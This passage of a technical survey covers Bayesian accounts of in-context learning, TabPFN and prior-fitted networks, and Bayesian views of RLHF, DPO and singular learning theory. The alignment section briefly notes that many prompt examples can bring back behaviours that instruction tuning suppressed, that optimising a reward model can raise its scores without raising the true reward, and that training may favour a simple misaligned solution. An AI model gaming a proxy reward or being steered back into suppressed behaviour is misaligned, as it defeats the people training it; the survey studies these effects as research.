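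It also led to new predictions, including that the number of steps before memorisation takes over should grow more than proportionally with the number of tasks. This happened in the urn experiments, though the last two points drifted away from the predicted curve. The formula also contradicts a report by Raventós and colleagues that, with enough tasks, a transformer only gets closer to the generalising predictor. In the urn task, Wurgaft and colleagues saw a slow drift towards memorising even with many tasks.

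Almost any behaviour can count as Bayesian if the prior is chosen after seeing the behaviour. For example, one result shows that deep ensembles perform exact Bayesian averaging under an unrestricted prior. Wurgaft and colleagues avoid most of this problem because they use only three fitted numbers to explain many training runs, including conditions left out of the fit. Their evidence is limited to behaviour on prompts drawn from the training tasks, where only two strategies matter. *Learning Source Structure* cites a similar limit found by Panwar and colleagues, whose transformers followed Bayesian predictions on several families of functions but departed from them outside the training families.

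### The martingale test

Nobody knows the prior that a commercial language model has absorbed from its training text, so researchers can't compare it with an exact posterior over all the tasks it might consider. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, looked for a property that every Bayesian must have, whatever the prior, when the order of the data doesn't matter. They settled on the martingale property:

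$$p(Z_{n+1}=z\mid Z_{1:n})=p(Z_{n+k}=z\mid Z_{1:n})\quad\text{for every }k\geq1.$$

Suppose a coin has landed heads three times in four tosses. A Bayesian with a flat prior gives heads a probability of (3+1)/(4+2) = 2/3 on the next toss. The Bayesian then makes up that toss at random, using this probability, and treats the result as real. After heads, the probability of heads on the following toss is 5/7, and after tails it is 4/7. The average is 2/3 × 5/7 + 1/3 × 4/7 = 2/3, the same as before. Data that a predictor invents contain no information about the coin, so they shouldn't change its prediction on average. Falck and colleagues call a change in this average an "introspective hallucination".

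They gave models a series of coin tosses, draws from a Gaussian, or short text records of patients' symptoms and diagnoses, and had the models continue each series many times. They then checked whether the averages stayed within the range expected from an exact Bayesian predictor. The models included Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

After 50 coin tosses, most models passed when they generated 25 more, with GPT-4 the main exception. Violations were more frequent when the models generated 100. On the Gaussian data, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. Falck and colleagues tested only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the patient records, and both failed. In a separate test, Llama 2's and GPT-3.5's uncertainty about a coin shrank more slowly with data than a Bayesian's would.

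Falck and colleagues wrote that these results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning in language models is Bayesian. The results rule out exact Bayesian inference that ignores the order of the data. But a Bayesian who suspected that the coin might change over time could also fail the test, and order matters in the text that language models are trained on. Small errors also build up over a long continuation. A model with a 1% chance of making an error at each step has a 63% chance of making at least one within 100 steps. For this reason, Falck and colleagues kept the continuations short and removed outliers.

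### What the violations cost

A violation of the martingale property may or may not matter for prediction. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models fail the exact test, and measure how much worse their predictions are as a result. Let $b$ be the Bayesian prediction and $q^g$ the model's prediction when the examples come in order $g$. Averaged over orderings, the model's error splits into two parts:

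$$\mathbb E_g\,\mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,q^g)=\mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,\bar q)+J,\qquad \bar q=\mathbb E_g\,q^g.$$

The first part is the error after averaging the model's predictions over orderings. The second, $J$, is the loss from using a single ordering, and is never negative. If the Bayesian probability of heads is 0.6, and a model predicts 0.5 for half the orderings and 0.7 for the other half, the averaged prediction is exactly right, but using a single ordering still adds a loss of about 0.03 bits per prediction.

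For Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba, the total error after 256 binary examples was 0.020 bits per prediction with 7 billion weights and 0.011 with 14 billion. These figures come from predictions that Chlon and colleagues had mixed with 1% of a uniform distribution to avoid extreme values. Such small errors are only weak evidence that the model is Bayesian. After 256 examples, the observed frequency is almost exactly the Bayesian answer, so a model that only counts would also do well.

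Short prompts better distinguish Bayesian prediction from frequency counting. After a single example, the observed frequencies give unseen symbols a probability of zero, whereas a Bayesian prediction still gives them some probability. Chlon and colleagues found that the models' predictions were closer to the Bayesian ones than to the raw frequencies, and that the margin was largest when there were few examples. They also tried a smoothed count that adds one to each total, but this is the Bayesian prediction under a flat prior, so it is a poor non-Bayesian alternative.

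The failed test has led to at least one new technique. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) builds on Falck and colleagues' approach and stabilises a language model's predictions so that they come closer to satisfying the martingale property.

### Inside small transformers

Only a few studies address the claim about mechanism. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) tests small transformers on tasks with a known posterior and too many possibilities to memorise, a set-up it calls a "wind tunnel". According to a follow-up, *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs* (2025), the transformers' uncertainty came within 0.1 bits of the Bayesian optimum on one task. On another, they tracked the hidden states of a random process with an error below 0.05 bits, even on sequences much longer than those in training.

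The attention weights, which control how much each position in the text draws on the others, also matched the exact posterior probabilities. This is more direct evidence about the mechanism than any comparison of outputs, but it doesn't prove that the network relies on this match. Testing that would involve altering the weights and checking whether the predictions change as Bayes' rule requires. The follow-up looks for similar structures in full-size language models, where the true posterior is unknown.

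### Choosing examples for a prompt

If a prompt works by telling the model which task to do, the best examples are the ones that identify the task most clearly. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Latent Variable Models*, turned this into a method for choosing examples:

1. Add ten new words to the vocabulary of a small language model to stand for the task. Train only the vectors for these words, so that placing them before an input helps the model give the right answer.
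2. For each candidate example, compute the probability that the model would produce the ten task words after reading it. By the Bayesian account, this estimates the posterior probability of the task.
3. Put the four highest-scoring examples in the prompt, and use the same prompt with larger models.

Scoring the examples separately assumes that they are independent and that all tasks have the same prior probability. A different set of four might work better, but searching every combination would take far too long.

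The chosen examples raised accuracy by an average of 12.5% relative to random ones across eight text classification datasets and eight GPT-2 and GPT-3 models. Wang and colleagues also tested the method on 200 school mathematics problems, using the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 to choose the examples. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model answering the problems | Random examples | Examples similar to the problem | Wang and colleagues' method |
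|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 11.4 | 13.1 | 19.3 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion weights | 17.0 | 18.3 | 21.6 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion weights | 50.2 | 53.5 | 54.3 |
| ChatGPT | 76.5 | 78.1 | 81.2 |

The method beat both alternatives on every model, but for the largest Llama 2 its lead over similar examples was less than two problems.

When Wang and colleagues replaced the trained task words with random ones, the method did no better than choosing examples at random. So the gain depends on the trained words containing information about the task. It's less clear that the gain depends on a posterior, since any good measure of how typical an example is might work. Dai and colleagues, whose rival account explains in-context learning as gradient descent, also used their account to derive a change to the transformer. Wang and colleagues put the gain from that change at 5.4%, on one small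 model.

This technique was derived from a Bayesian explanation of in-context learning, and Wang and colleagues say it was the first effective algorithm to come from one. It doesn't appear to have become common practice. Picking similar examples requires no training, and newer models can do most such tasks from a written instruction alone.

### Predicting the effect of more examples

The last column of the table for the two competing tasks shows how the probability of the next example grows with the number already seen. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, turned that calculation into a formula that they could fit to real models:

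$$p_n=\frac{\rho_+P_+^{\,Kn+1}+\rho_-P_-^{\,Kn+1}}{\rho_+P_+^{\,Kn}+\rho_-P_-^{\,Kn}}.$$

Here $\rho_+$ and $\rho_-$ are the prior probabilities of the intended task and its rivals, and $P_+$ and $P_-$ are the probabilities of each example under the intended task and under its rivals. $K$ lets an example count for more or less than one Bayesian update. With $K=1$ and the numbers from the worked example, the formula reproduces the column.

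They compared it with three formulas that have no Bayesian derivation, using seven Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 405 billion weights and small models trained on Xie and colleagues' artificial text. The errors below are relative to the average probability.

| Formula | Artificial text, fit to all points | Artificial text, predicted from the first 5% | Gemma and Llama, fit to all points |
|---|---|---|---|
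| Power law | 0.027 | 0.062 | 0.168 |
| Bounded power law | 0.027 | 0.114 | 0.164 |
| Logistic curve | 0.027 | 0.081 | 0.160 |
| Bayesian | 0.028 | 0.049 | 0.163 |

In models trained on data that fit its assumptions, the Bayesian formula was clearly best at predicting the effect of many examples from the effect of a few. On Gemma and Llama, most differences between the formulas were not statistically significant, but the logistic curve did significantly better than the Bayesian one. Arora and colleagues therefore don't claim to have shown that language models are Bayesian learners.

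The formula's main attraction is that its parameters can be interpreted. When Arora and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 before and after instruction tuning, they found that tuning had lowered the prior probability of unwanted behaviours, but enough examples in a prompt could still bring them back. This is consistent with the worked example, where cutting the intended task's prior probability from 0.1 to 0.001 only raises the number of examples needed to make it the more likely task from five to fifteen. Other researchers had already observed that long prompts can undo this kind of training, so the formula explained a known effect. On the artificial text, however, all four formulas fitted less well after training on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs, which changed the probabilities within each task as well as the prior.

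### Prompting and steering together

Activation steering is another way to change a model's behaviour without retraining it, by adding a fixed vector to the network's internal activations. The vector might, for instance, make the model more agreeable. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), Eric Bigelow and colleagues proposed that steering changes the prior odds of a behaviour, while examples in the prompt supply evidence. The two effects should add on a log scale. In the worked example, a vector that multiplies the odds by 2.56, or $1.6^2$, would have the same effect as two prompt examples.

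The probability of a behaviour should then follow an S-shaped curve as examples accumulate, and stronger steering should shift the curve sideways. Bigelow and colleagues found this pattern in an 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model, and their formula predicted the curves for steering strengths they had left out of the fit. They also tested Qwen and Gemma models of similar size.

This is probably the best novel prediction from the Bayesian account of full-size language models, because it connects two interventions that researchers had mostly studied separately. But the prediction is about behaviour, and any theory in which both interventions add to the same internal score would imply the same curves, whether or not that score represents a posterior. So far the result helps researchers predict the effects of steering but has not changed how developers build or train models.

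### Training models to be more Bayesian

Other researchers have trained language models to reason in a more Bayesian way. In "Bayesian teaching enables probabilistic reasoning in large language models" (2026), Linlu Qiu and colleagues had language models recommend flights to a simulated user over several rounds. The models had to infer the user's preferences from earlier choices, and models without extra training improved little after the first round. They then trained models to imitate an exact Bayesian predictor on the same task. This worked better than training on the correct answers, even though the predictor often guessed wrong in early rounds, when it had little evidence. The skill also carried over to recommending hotels and products.

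Training on correct answers is a good baseline because it changes what the model imitates but keeps the task the same. A model that sees only correct answers learns to guess the right flight before the evidence supports it, while the Bayesian predictor's guesses show how to revise a belief. But this technique doesn't support the claim that language models already perform Bayesian inference, because models that did it well wouldn't need the training.

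Some later research has followed this approach. *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites Qiu and colleagues, and *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) has a similar aim. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) addresses a different problem. Users of ordinary in-context learning can't control how much a model relies on its prior and how much on the examples. The paper proposes adding a setting for this, much as MacKay's decay constant set the strength of the prior on a network's weights.

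## From 2021: transformers trained to do Bayesian inference

Most of the methods covered so far approximate a posterior over weights and then average predictions over it. In *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021) instead trained a transformer, which they called a prior-data fitted network (PFN), to output the posterior predictive directly. TabPFN, the best-known PFN, makes predictions from tabular data and now outranks the decision-tree methods that dominated that task for 20 years. PFNs are probably the best example of a Bayesian idea leading to a competitive system, although they were Bayesian from the start rather than a reinterpretation of an existing method.

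### Learning from invented datasets

Training a PFN requires no real data. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a task from the prior. A task is any rule that generates data, such as a coin with a certain bias or a neural network with random weights.
2. Use the task to generate a small dataset of inputs and labels.
3. Hide one of the labels (in practice, several).
4. Show the transformer the rest of the dataset and the input with the missing label, and adjust its weights to give the hidden label a higher probability.

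Each training step uses a dataset from a new task. After millions of these datasets, the weights stay fixed. To apply the network to a real problem, the user gives it the labelled examples and a new input, and it returns the prediction in a single forward pass. This is in-context learning that was designed deliberately.

The coin from the martingale test shows why this produces Bayesian predictions. After three heads in four tosses, a Bayesian with a flat prior gives heads a probability of 2/3. If the simulated coins follow the same prior, two thirds of those with that record land heads on the next toss, so the network minimizes its average log loss on them by also outputting 2/3, without having to represent a posterior over biases.

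The general argument is nearly as short. Let $q_\theta(y\mid x,D)$ be the network's prediction for input $x$ after seeing dataset $D$. The average loss over everything the prior can generate is

$$\mathbb E\big[-\log q_\theta(y\mid x,D)\big]=\mathbb E_{x,D}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid x,D)\,\|\,q_\theta(\cdot\mid x,D)\big)\Big]+\text{constant},$$

where $p(\cdot\mid x,D)$ is the exact posterior predictive. The constant is the uncertainty that remains even for a perfect Bayesian, and no choice of $\theta$ can change it. Lowering the loss therefore brings the network closer to the posterior predictive, on average over the prior.

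Variational inference and Markov chain Monte Carlo need formulas for the prior and the likelihood, whereas a PFN needs only a program that generates datasets. This allows much more unusual priors. Müller and colleagues used a prior over network architectures as well as weights, so each prediction averages over different numbers of layers and units.

For Gaussian processes, where the exact answer is known, the PFN's predictions were almost indistinguishable from it. Müller and colleagues then tested PFNs on real tables, each with two classes and only 30 labelled rows. The times below cover the whole benchmark, including tuning the other methods.

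| Method | Average rank (lower is better) | Calibration error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PFN with a prior over neural networks | 2.79 | 0.025 | 13 seconds |
| XGBoost (boosted decision trees) | 3.36 | 0.066 | 21 hours |
| Logistic regression | 4.69 | 0.157 | 10 minutes |
| Bayesian neural network, variational inference | 5.00 | 0.089 | 12 hours |

Thirty rows is a favourable setting for a Bayesian method because the prior matters most when data are scarce. The 13 seconds also exclude a one-time training run of about three hours on synthetic data.

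### TabPFN

Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *TabPFN*, turned the idea into a general classifier for small tables. The classifier takes less than a second and has no settings to tune. The first version handled up to 1,000 rows and 100 columns. Their second version, published in *Nature* as *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (2025), handles up to 10,000 rows, 500 columns and 10 classes, and adds regression.

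Its prior is a program that generates causal systems. For each dataset, the program draws a random graph whose arrows run from causes to effects. Random noise enters at the top and passes along the arrows, where small neural networks, decision trees and other functions transform it. The program then picks some points in the graph as the table's columns and another as the label. A column may be a cause of the label, an effect of it, or unrelated to it. Finally, the program distorts some columns and deletes some values so that the transformer learns to handle messy tables.

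Training used about 130 million such datasets and took two weeks on eight consumer graphics cards. Hollmann and colleagues tested the network on 29 classification and 28 regression datasets. They scaled the scores so that the best method on each dataset got 1 and the worst got 0. CatBoost, another system of boosted trees, was the strongest single competitor.

| Method | Classification | Regression |
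|---|---|---|
| TabPFN, default settings | 0.939 | 0.923 |
| CatBoost, default settings | 0.752 | 0.872 |
| TabPFN, tuned | 0.952 | 0.968 |
| CatBoost, tuned | 0.822 | 0.875 |

With default settings, TabPFN took 2.8 seconds per classification dataset and beat competitors that had been tuned for four hours. It also beat AutoGluon, which tunes and combines many kinds of model and scored 0.914 on classification. On regression, TabPFN beat AutoGluon only after some tuning and ensembling of its own.

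This scaling can make small differences in accuracy look large. TabPFN's speed advantage also reverses once the models are deployed. With 10,000 training rows and 10 columns, TabPFN took 0.2 seconds per prediction and CatBoost took 0.0002. Still, TabPFN was compared with well-tuned baselines on real data, a harder test than most derived techniques in Bayesian deep learning faced.

### Versions and benchmarks up to 2026

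Hollmann now works at Prior Labs, which develops TabPFN. The newest version of TabPFN came out in September 2026, and Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) gives the limits of each release.

| Version | Rows | Columns | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version (2022) | 1,000 | 100 | 26 million |
| Version 2 (2025) | 10,000 | 500 | 7 to 11 million |
| Version 2.5 (2025) | 100,000 | 2,000 | 10 to 11 million |
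| Version 3 (2026) | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 53 to 58 million |
| Version 3.5 (2026) | 1,000,000 | 6,000 | 220 million |

The main public ranking is *TabArena* (2025), which uses 51 real datasets selected from 1,053. At launch, it found that foundation models matched or beat boosted trees on small datasets. By September 2026, a variant of TabPFN-3.5 that spends extra computation on each prediction ranked first of 89 methods. It won 57% of comparisons with the best rival foundation model and 96% with the best method that isn't a foundation model.

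A second benchmark, *Beyond IID* (2026), contains harder cases, such as predicting for a hospital or a period absent from the training data. Earlier foundation models did worse than tuned conventional methods on many of these. TabPFN-3.5 ranks first overall, but tuned ensembles of ordinary neural networks still lead on the largest tables and on data split by group or time. For some of the grouped datasets, Prior Labs departed slightly from the benchmark's procedure by giving TabPFN the group each row belonged to.

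Neither benchmark is fully independent of TabPFN, because Frank Hutter and Lennart Purucker helped create all three. Outside evidence is more mixed. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* (2026) found no clear advantage for the foundation models. *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models* (2026) applied TabPFN to a new field and reported that it takes a fraction of the time needed to tune and fit XGBoost.

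People are using the technique, though. Prior Labs counts hundreds of published applications and millions of downloads, and other groups have built competing models, including Google's TabFM and the open TabICLv2.

### Where the idea came from

Müller and colleagues released the first PFN paper in December 2021, a month after Xie and colleagues explained in-context learning in language models as inference about a hidden task. They don't cite that explanation and, given the timing, are very unlikely to have built on it.

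*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) is a closer precursor. Researchers were already training networks with memory on many related tasks so that the networks learned to adapt to new ones. Ortega and colleagues, at DeepMind, interpreted this practice in Bayesian terms. They argued that such training turns the hard problem of inference over a sequence into ordinary regression, and that the trained network behaves almost as if it had a probabilistic model of the tasks.

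Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues tested this in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), using prediction and gambling tasks with known optimal solutions. The trained agents behaved like the optimal ones, and the internal states of the two kinds of agent were similar enough that each could approximately simulate the other. The researchers suggested using meta-training to approximate Bayesian agents for tasks that have no tractable model, which is very close to what a PFN does.

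Müller and colleagues give this reading little credit as a source of PFNs. They mention Ortega and colleagues in a single clause, as having adapted simulation-based inference to sequences, and don't cite Mikulik and colleagues. In simulation-based inference, scientists train a network on a simulator's output to infer the simulator's parameters. Müller and colleagues present their own method as a related one that predicts labels instead of parameters. They say their proof extends a 2019 derivation by Jonathan Gordon and colleagues, and they compare their approach with neural processes, a family of networks that also learn to predict from a set of examples.

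So the Bayesian goal came first, and the Bayesian reading of meta-learning was at most a minor influence. The goal shaped the design because, with it in mind, Müller and colleagues knew what a network trained on invented data would compute and had a reason to put their effort into how that data was generated.

Other people might have developed PFNs without it. Nagler (2023), in *Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, says that Tung Nguyen and Aditya Grover proposed essentially the same idea concurrently, starting from neural processes. Müller, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of Bayesian Prediction Is Prior-Fitted*, instead describe Nguyen and Grover's work as a port of the PFN architecture.

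Researchers later used Bayesian inference to explain models as well as to design them. In *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations*, Müller, Hollmann and Hutter (2024) used the posterior to explain how in-context learners handle tasks they have never seen.

### How far the network is from the posterior predictive

The proof applies to the best possible network on datasets like those in training. Nagler pointed out that users apply these networks well outside those conditions. The first TabPFN was trained on datasets of up to about 1,000 rows, and its predictions kept improving when it received more. Nothing guarantees that its predictions at those sizes match Bayesian inference under any prior. The same applies to the *Nature* version, which was trained on datasets of at most 2,048 rows and tested on datasets of up to 10,000.

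Nagler proposed a non-Bayesian explanation, in which a PFN is a fixed prediction rule with many settings tuned in advance on synthetic data. A simple rule of this kind predicts by averaging the labels of all examples within a certain distance of the new input. With more data, the variance of this average falls. But if the distance stays the same, the rule keeps averaging over examples that differ, and the resulting bias never goes away.

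Nagler proved that a transformer's variance falls in a similar way because its attention spreads over more examples, and that distant examples always have some influence. TabPFN should therefore keep improving past 1,000 rows, but only because its predictions become less noisy. In a simulation with five input variables, its variance fell in proportion to $1/n$, and its bias stopped falling at about 1,000 rows.

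The analysis also suggested a remedy, which is to give the network only the training examples nearest to the new input. The bias then kept falling, though the variance was slightly higher. A theory that doesn't use a posterior therefore explained what the Bayesian account had left open, and it also led to this technique.

The coin example shows another departure from Bayesian inference. A Bayesian with a flat prior gives heads a probability of 4/5 after three heads in three tosses, and 31/32 after 30 in 30. The original PFN architecture makes the same prediction in both cases, because attention averages the examples, and the average of identical examples doesn't depend on how many there are. Müller, Reuter and colleagues demonstrated this failure themselves. The *Nature* version works around it by attaching a random number to every row.

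They also ran a small version of Falck and colleagues' martingale test. The PFN failed slightly over the first few steps because its predictions became more confident, but they then stabilised.

TabPFN also averages its predictions over several differently processed copies of the table and sharpens its probabilities with a temperature of 0.9. Neither step would be necessary if it computed the exact posterior predictive under the right prior.

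The match can be very good, though, when the prior is simple and the data resemble the training data. *Universal priors* (2026) compared a transformer's answers with the exact Bayesian ones under priors that allowed only 2, 5 or 10 possibilities. The two differed by only a small amount relative to their errors.

### A prior tuned on real tables

Approximating the posterior predictive closely helps only if the prior resembles real data, and the designers used real datasets to design the prior. For the 2021 experiments on tables, Müller and colleagues chose the prior's settings by testing them on six real datasets. For the *Nature* version, Hollmann and colleagues ran a random search over priors and kept what worked best on development datasets that were separate from the test datasets.

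Later changes to the prior targeted known weaknesses. For version 3.5, Prior Labs adjusted the generator to produce more tables with many columns, grouped rows, or categories that take many values. It also borrowed ideas from the generator of its competitor TabICLv2. According to *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), the TabICL models use XGBoost to build some of the causal links in their synthetic data, so they are trained partly on patterns produced by the method they were meant to outperform.

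Tuning the prior this way is closer to choosing a weight decay strength on a validation set than to stating what somebody believes before seeing data, although it adjusts a whole program instead of one number. Nagler describes the prior as a distribution over tasks on which the predictor should do well, which fits the practice better. Nobody seems to have measured how much of TabPFN's lead comes from this tuning. Prior Labs credits the gains of version 3.5 partly to the prior, but also to a larger network and better encodings of the table's cells.

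Despite the tuning, the Bayesian account still explains what the network's probabilities mean. *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that TabPFN's uncertainty is closely tied to the designed prior. A user whose data look nothing like the invented tables has no particular reason to trust its uncertainty estimates.

*Real-TabPFN* (2025) trained the second version of TabPFN further on a curated set of real datasets, which improved its performance on most of the test datasets. The synthetic prior therefore lacked something that real tables have in common.

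Training on real datasets still fits the Bayesian account, because they are draws from whatever process produces real problems. The same proof applies, with a prior that nobody has to write down. But by that argument, any model trained to predict across many datasets is approximately Bayesian, whatever its designers intended. There are also far fewer real tables than synthetic ones, and Raventós and colleagues found that a transformer trained on too few tasks learns a prior that covers only those tasks.

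*Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that some competitors train on real tables. Prior Labs, however, describes only synthetic training data for TabPFN-3.5, so a well-tuned generator is evidently enough to reach the top of the rankings. Müller, Reuter and colleagues expect PFNs to take over most Bayesian prediction, except on very large problems such as language modelling, where they think non-Bayesian methods will probably always do better.

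## From 2022: Bayesian theory in AI alignment

AI alignment is the problem of making sure that an AI system is trying to do what a human wants, a definition adopted in *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025). Engineers have found most alignment methods by trial and error, much as they found dropout. Some researchers doubt that trial and error will be enough for more capable systems, and work on principled alignment theory. They try to derive what a safe learner should do, or explain why training produces the behaviour it does, before or apart from experimenting. Several of these theories are Bayesian, so the history of Bayesian ideas in deep learning may help show how much to expect from them.

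### The penalty in training on human feedback

The closest parallel to weight decay and dropout is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers from a language model, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they prefer. Engineers then fine-tune the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI did this in 2019 and added a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Their reasons were practical, and one was that a reward model is unreliable on text unlike its training data.

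Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, gave the penalty a Bayesian reading. Let $\pi_0(x)$ be the probability of a text $x$ under the original model, which serves as the reference, and $\pi(x)$ its probability under the fine-tuned model. With reward $r(x)$ and penalty strength $\beta$, training tries to maximise

$$J(\pi)=\sum_x\pi(x)\,r(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

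Writing out the KL divergence and collecting terms gives

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\sum_x\pi(x)\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}.$$

The denominator does not add up to 1 over all texts, so we divide it by its total, $Z$, to get a probability distribution $\pi^*$:

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*),\qquad \pi^*(x)=\frac{\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}{Z}.$$

$Z$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the best possible model is $\pi^*$.

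Suppose there are two answers, with reference probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and rewards of 0 and 1, and let $\beta=0.5$. The reward multiplies the second answer's probability by $e^2\approx7.39$, which gives 0.9 and 0.739, or about 0.55 and 0.45 after rescaling. Without the penalty, the best model would always give the second answer.

The formula for $\pi^*$ has the form of Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior, $e^{r(x)/\beta}$ as the likelihood, and the text being optimal as the "observation". Lowering both rewards by 1, to −1 and 0, makes the likelihoods valid probabilities, 0.135 and 1, and leaves the posterior at 0.55 and 0.45. The training objective becomes a variational lower bound, so RLHF is variational inference.

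However, nobody observes that a text is optimal, and the exponential is a choice that makes the two formulas match. Korbak and colleagues call it the standard way to turn a reward into a distribution, but also mention other ways. For example, if a chatbot must never swear, one can set the probability of every text with a swear word to zero and rescale the remaining probabilities.

"RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference" argues that the main benefit of the Bayesian view is to separate the choice of a target distribution from the method of reaching it. One can approximate the same target by fine-tuning, or by sampling from the original model and discarding unacceptable answers. The paper also argues that RLHF works because it minimises divergence from a target distribution, not because it maximises reward. Maximising reward without a penalty for moving away from the original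 model makes the output repetitive and less fluent. Generative Distributional Control, which minimises a divergence but isn't reinforcement learning, gets results comparable to RLHF. However, it dates from 2021, so it didn't come from this paper.

Korbak and colleagues conceded that their account gave little guidance on settings such as $\beta$. It also didn't fully explain why, as Yuntao Bai and colleagues had found, the average reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model. The formula implies this relationship for small updates. If the reward has variance $v$ under the reference model, the average reward rises by about $v/\beta$ and the divergence by about $v/(2\beta^2)$, so the gain in reward is about $\sqrt{2v\,\mathrm{KL}}$. But the KL divergence grows with the square of almost any small change to a distribution, so this is weak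 evidence for the Bayesian account. The small-update argument also doesn't explain why the pattern lasted throughout training.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which uses the Bayesian reading to reason about how fine-tuned models will behave, reports that the explicit penalty often makes little difference in practice. Stopping training once the model has moved a set distance from the reference works about as well. At the same distance, the penalty raised the reward model's scores but not the true reward they stand for. A run that stops early may not end near $\pi^*$, so the formula may poorly predict how such a model will behave. Some later methods omit the penalty altogether, including DAPO (2025), which ByteDance and Tsinghua University developed for training reasoning models.

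### Direct preference optimisation

The formula for the optimum did lead to a popular technique. Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO) in 2023. They solved the formula for the reward:

$$r(x)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(x)}{\pi_0(x)}+\beta\log Z.$$

Nobody can compute $Z$ for a language model, because it is a sum over every possible text. But a standard model of human choices, the Bradley–Terry model, says that the probability of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards, and $Z$ cancels from the difference. One can therefore train the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, $x_+$ and $x_-$, with the loss

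$$-\log\,\mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(x_+)}{\pi_0(x_+)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(x_-)}{\pi_0(x_-)}\right).$$

In the example with two answers, the expression in brackets is 0.5 × log(0.45/0.1) − 0.5 × log(0.55/0.9), or about 1, which is the difference between the rewards we started with. DPO is much simpler to run because it needs no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. The Llama 3 developers used it in 2024.

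DPO draws more on older control theory than on the Bayesian reading of RLHF. For the optimum, Rafailov and colleagues cite earlier work, including a 2007 paper on robot control by Jan Peters and Stefan Schaal and a 2022 paper on matching distributions that Korbak co-wrote. Researchers had used the name "KL-control" for fine-tuning language models since 2017. Korbak and colleagues trace their account to control as inference, a framework that Sergey Levine reviewed in 2018, in which one chooses actions by assuming that they are optimal and inferring what they must be. The two traditions therefore overlap, and the Bayesian reading could deserve some of the credit, but the derivation requires only the algebra above and doesn't depend on interpreting $\pi_0$ as a prior.

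### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory concerns the posterior over a network's weights. Sumio Watanabe developed it over more than two decades as a general theory of Bayesian learning. Training can produce networks that do equally well on every test but behave differently elsewhere, and alignment researchers took up the theory to find out which of these networks training will favour.

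MacKay had answered a similar question with the Occam factor, which treats the posterior around each solution as a Gaussian. In that approximation, each weight that the data determine lowers the log evidence by about $\tfrac12\log n$, where $n$ is the number of examples. Neural networks break the approximation because one can often change the weights in some direction without changing the loss at all. The curvature in such a direction is zero, which makes the curvature matrix singular. Watanabe's formula for the evidence $Z_n(U)$ contributed by a region $U$ of weight space still holds in this case:

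$$-\log Z_n(U)\approx n\,\ell_n(u)+\lambda(u)\log n.$$

Here $u$ is the best solution in the region, $\ell_n(u)$ is its average loss on the training examples, and $\lambda(u)$ is its local learning coefficient. The left-hand side is the region's free energy, and the posterior gives more probability to regions with lower free energy.

The coefficient $\lambda$ measures how quickly the volume of weight settings whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum shrinks as $\varepsilon$ decreases. This volume is roughly proportional to $\varepsilon^\lambda$. For one weight with loss $w^2$, these settings lie between $-\sqrt\varepsilon$ and $\sqrt\varepsilon$, so $\lambda=1/2$, as in MacKay's approximation. For loss $w^4$, which has a flatter minimum, $\lambda=1/4$. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to $\lambda$. A network with billions of weights can therefore have a low coefficient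 and count as simple, which is how the theory explains why large networks overfit less than statisticians once expected.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues apply this to a choice between a simple solution that is misaligned and a complex one that does what the designers intended. Suppose the complex solution's average loss is 0.01 lower but its coefficient is 5 higher.

| Training examples | Advantage of the complex solution from its fit | Advantage of the simple solution from its simplicity | The posterior favours |
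|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 34.5 | Simple, misaligned |
| 4,170 | 41.7 | 41.7 | Neither |
| 10,000 | 100 | 46.1 | Complex, intended |

The advantages are on a log scale, so at 1,000 examples the odds in favour of the misaligned solution are about $e^{24.5}$ to 1. It is favoured even though the training data are correct and the intended solution fits them better. The switch from one solution to the other is abrupt, and proponents compare it to a phase transition such as water freezing.

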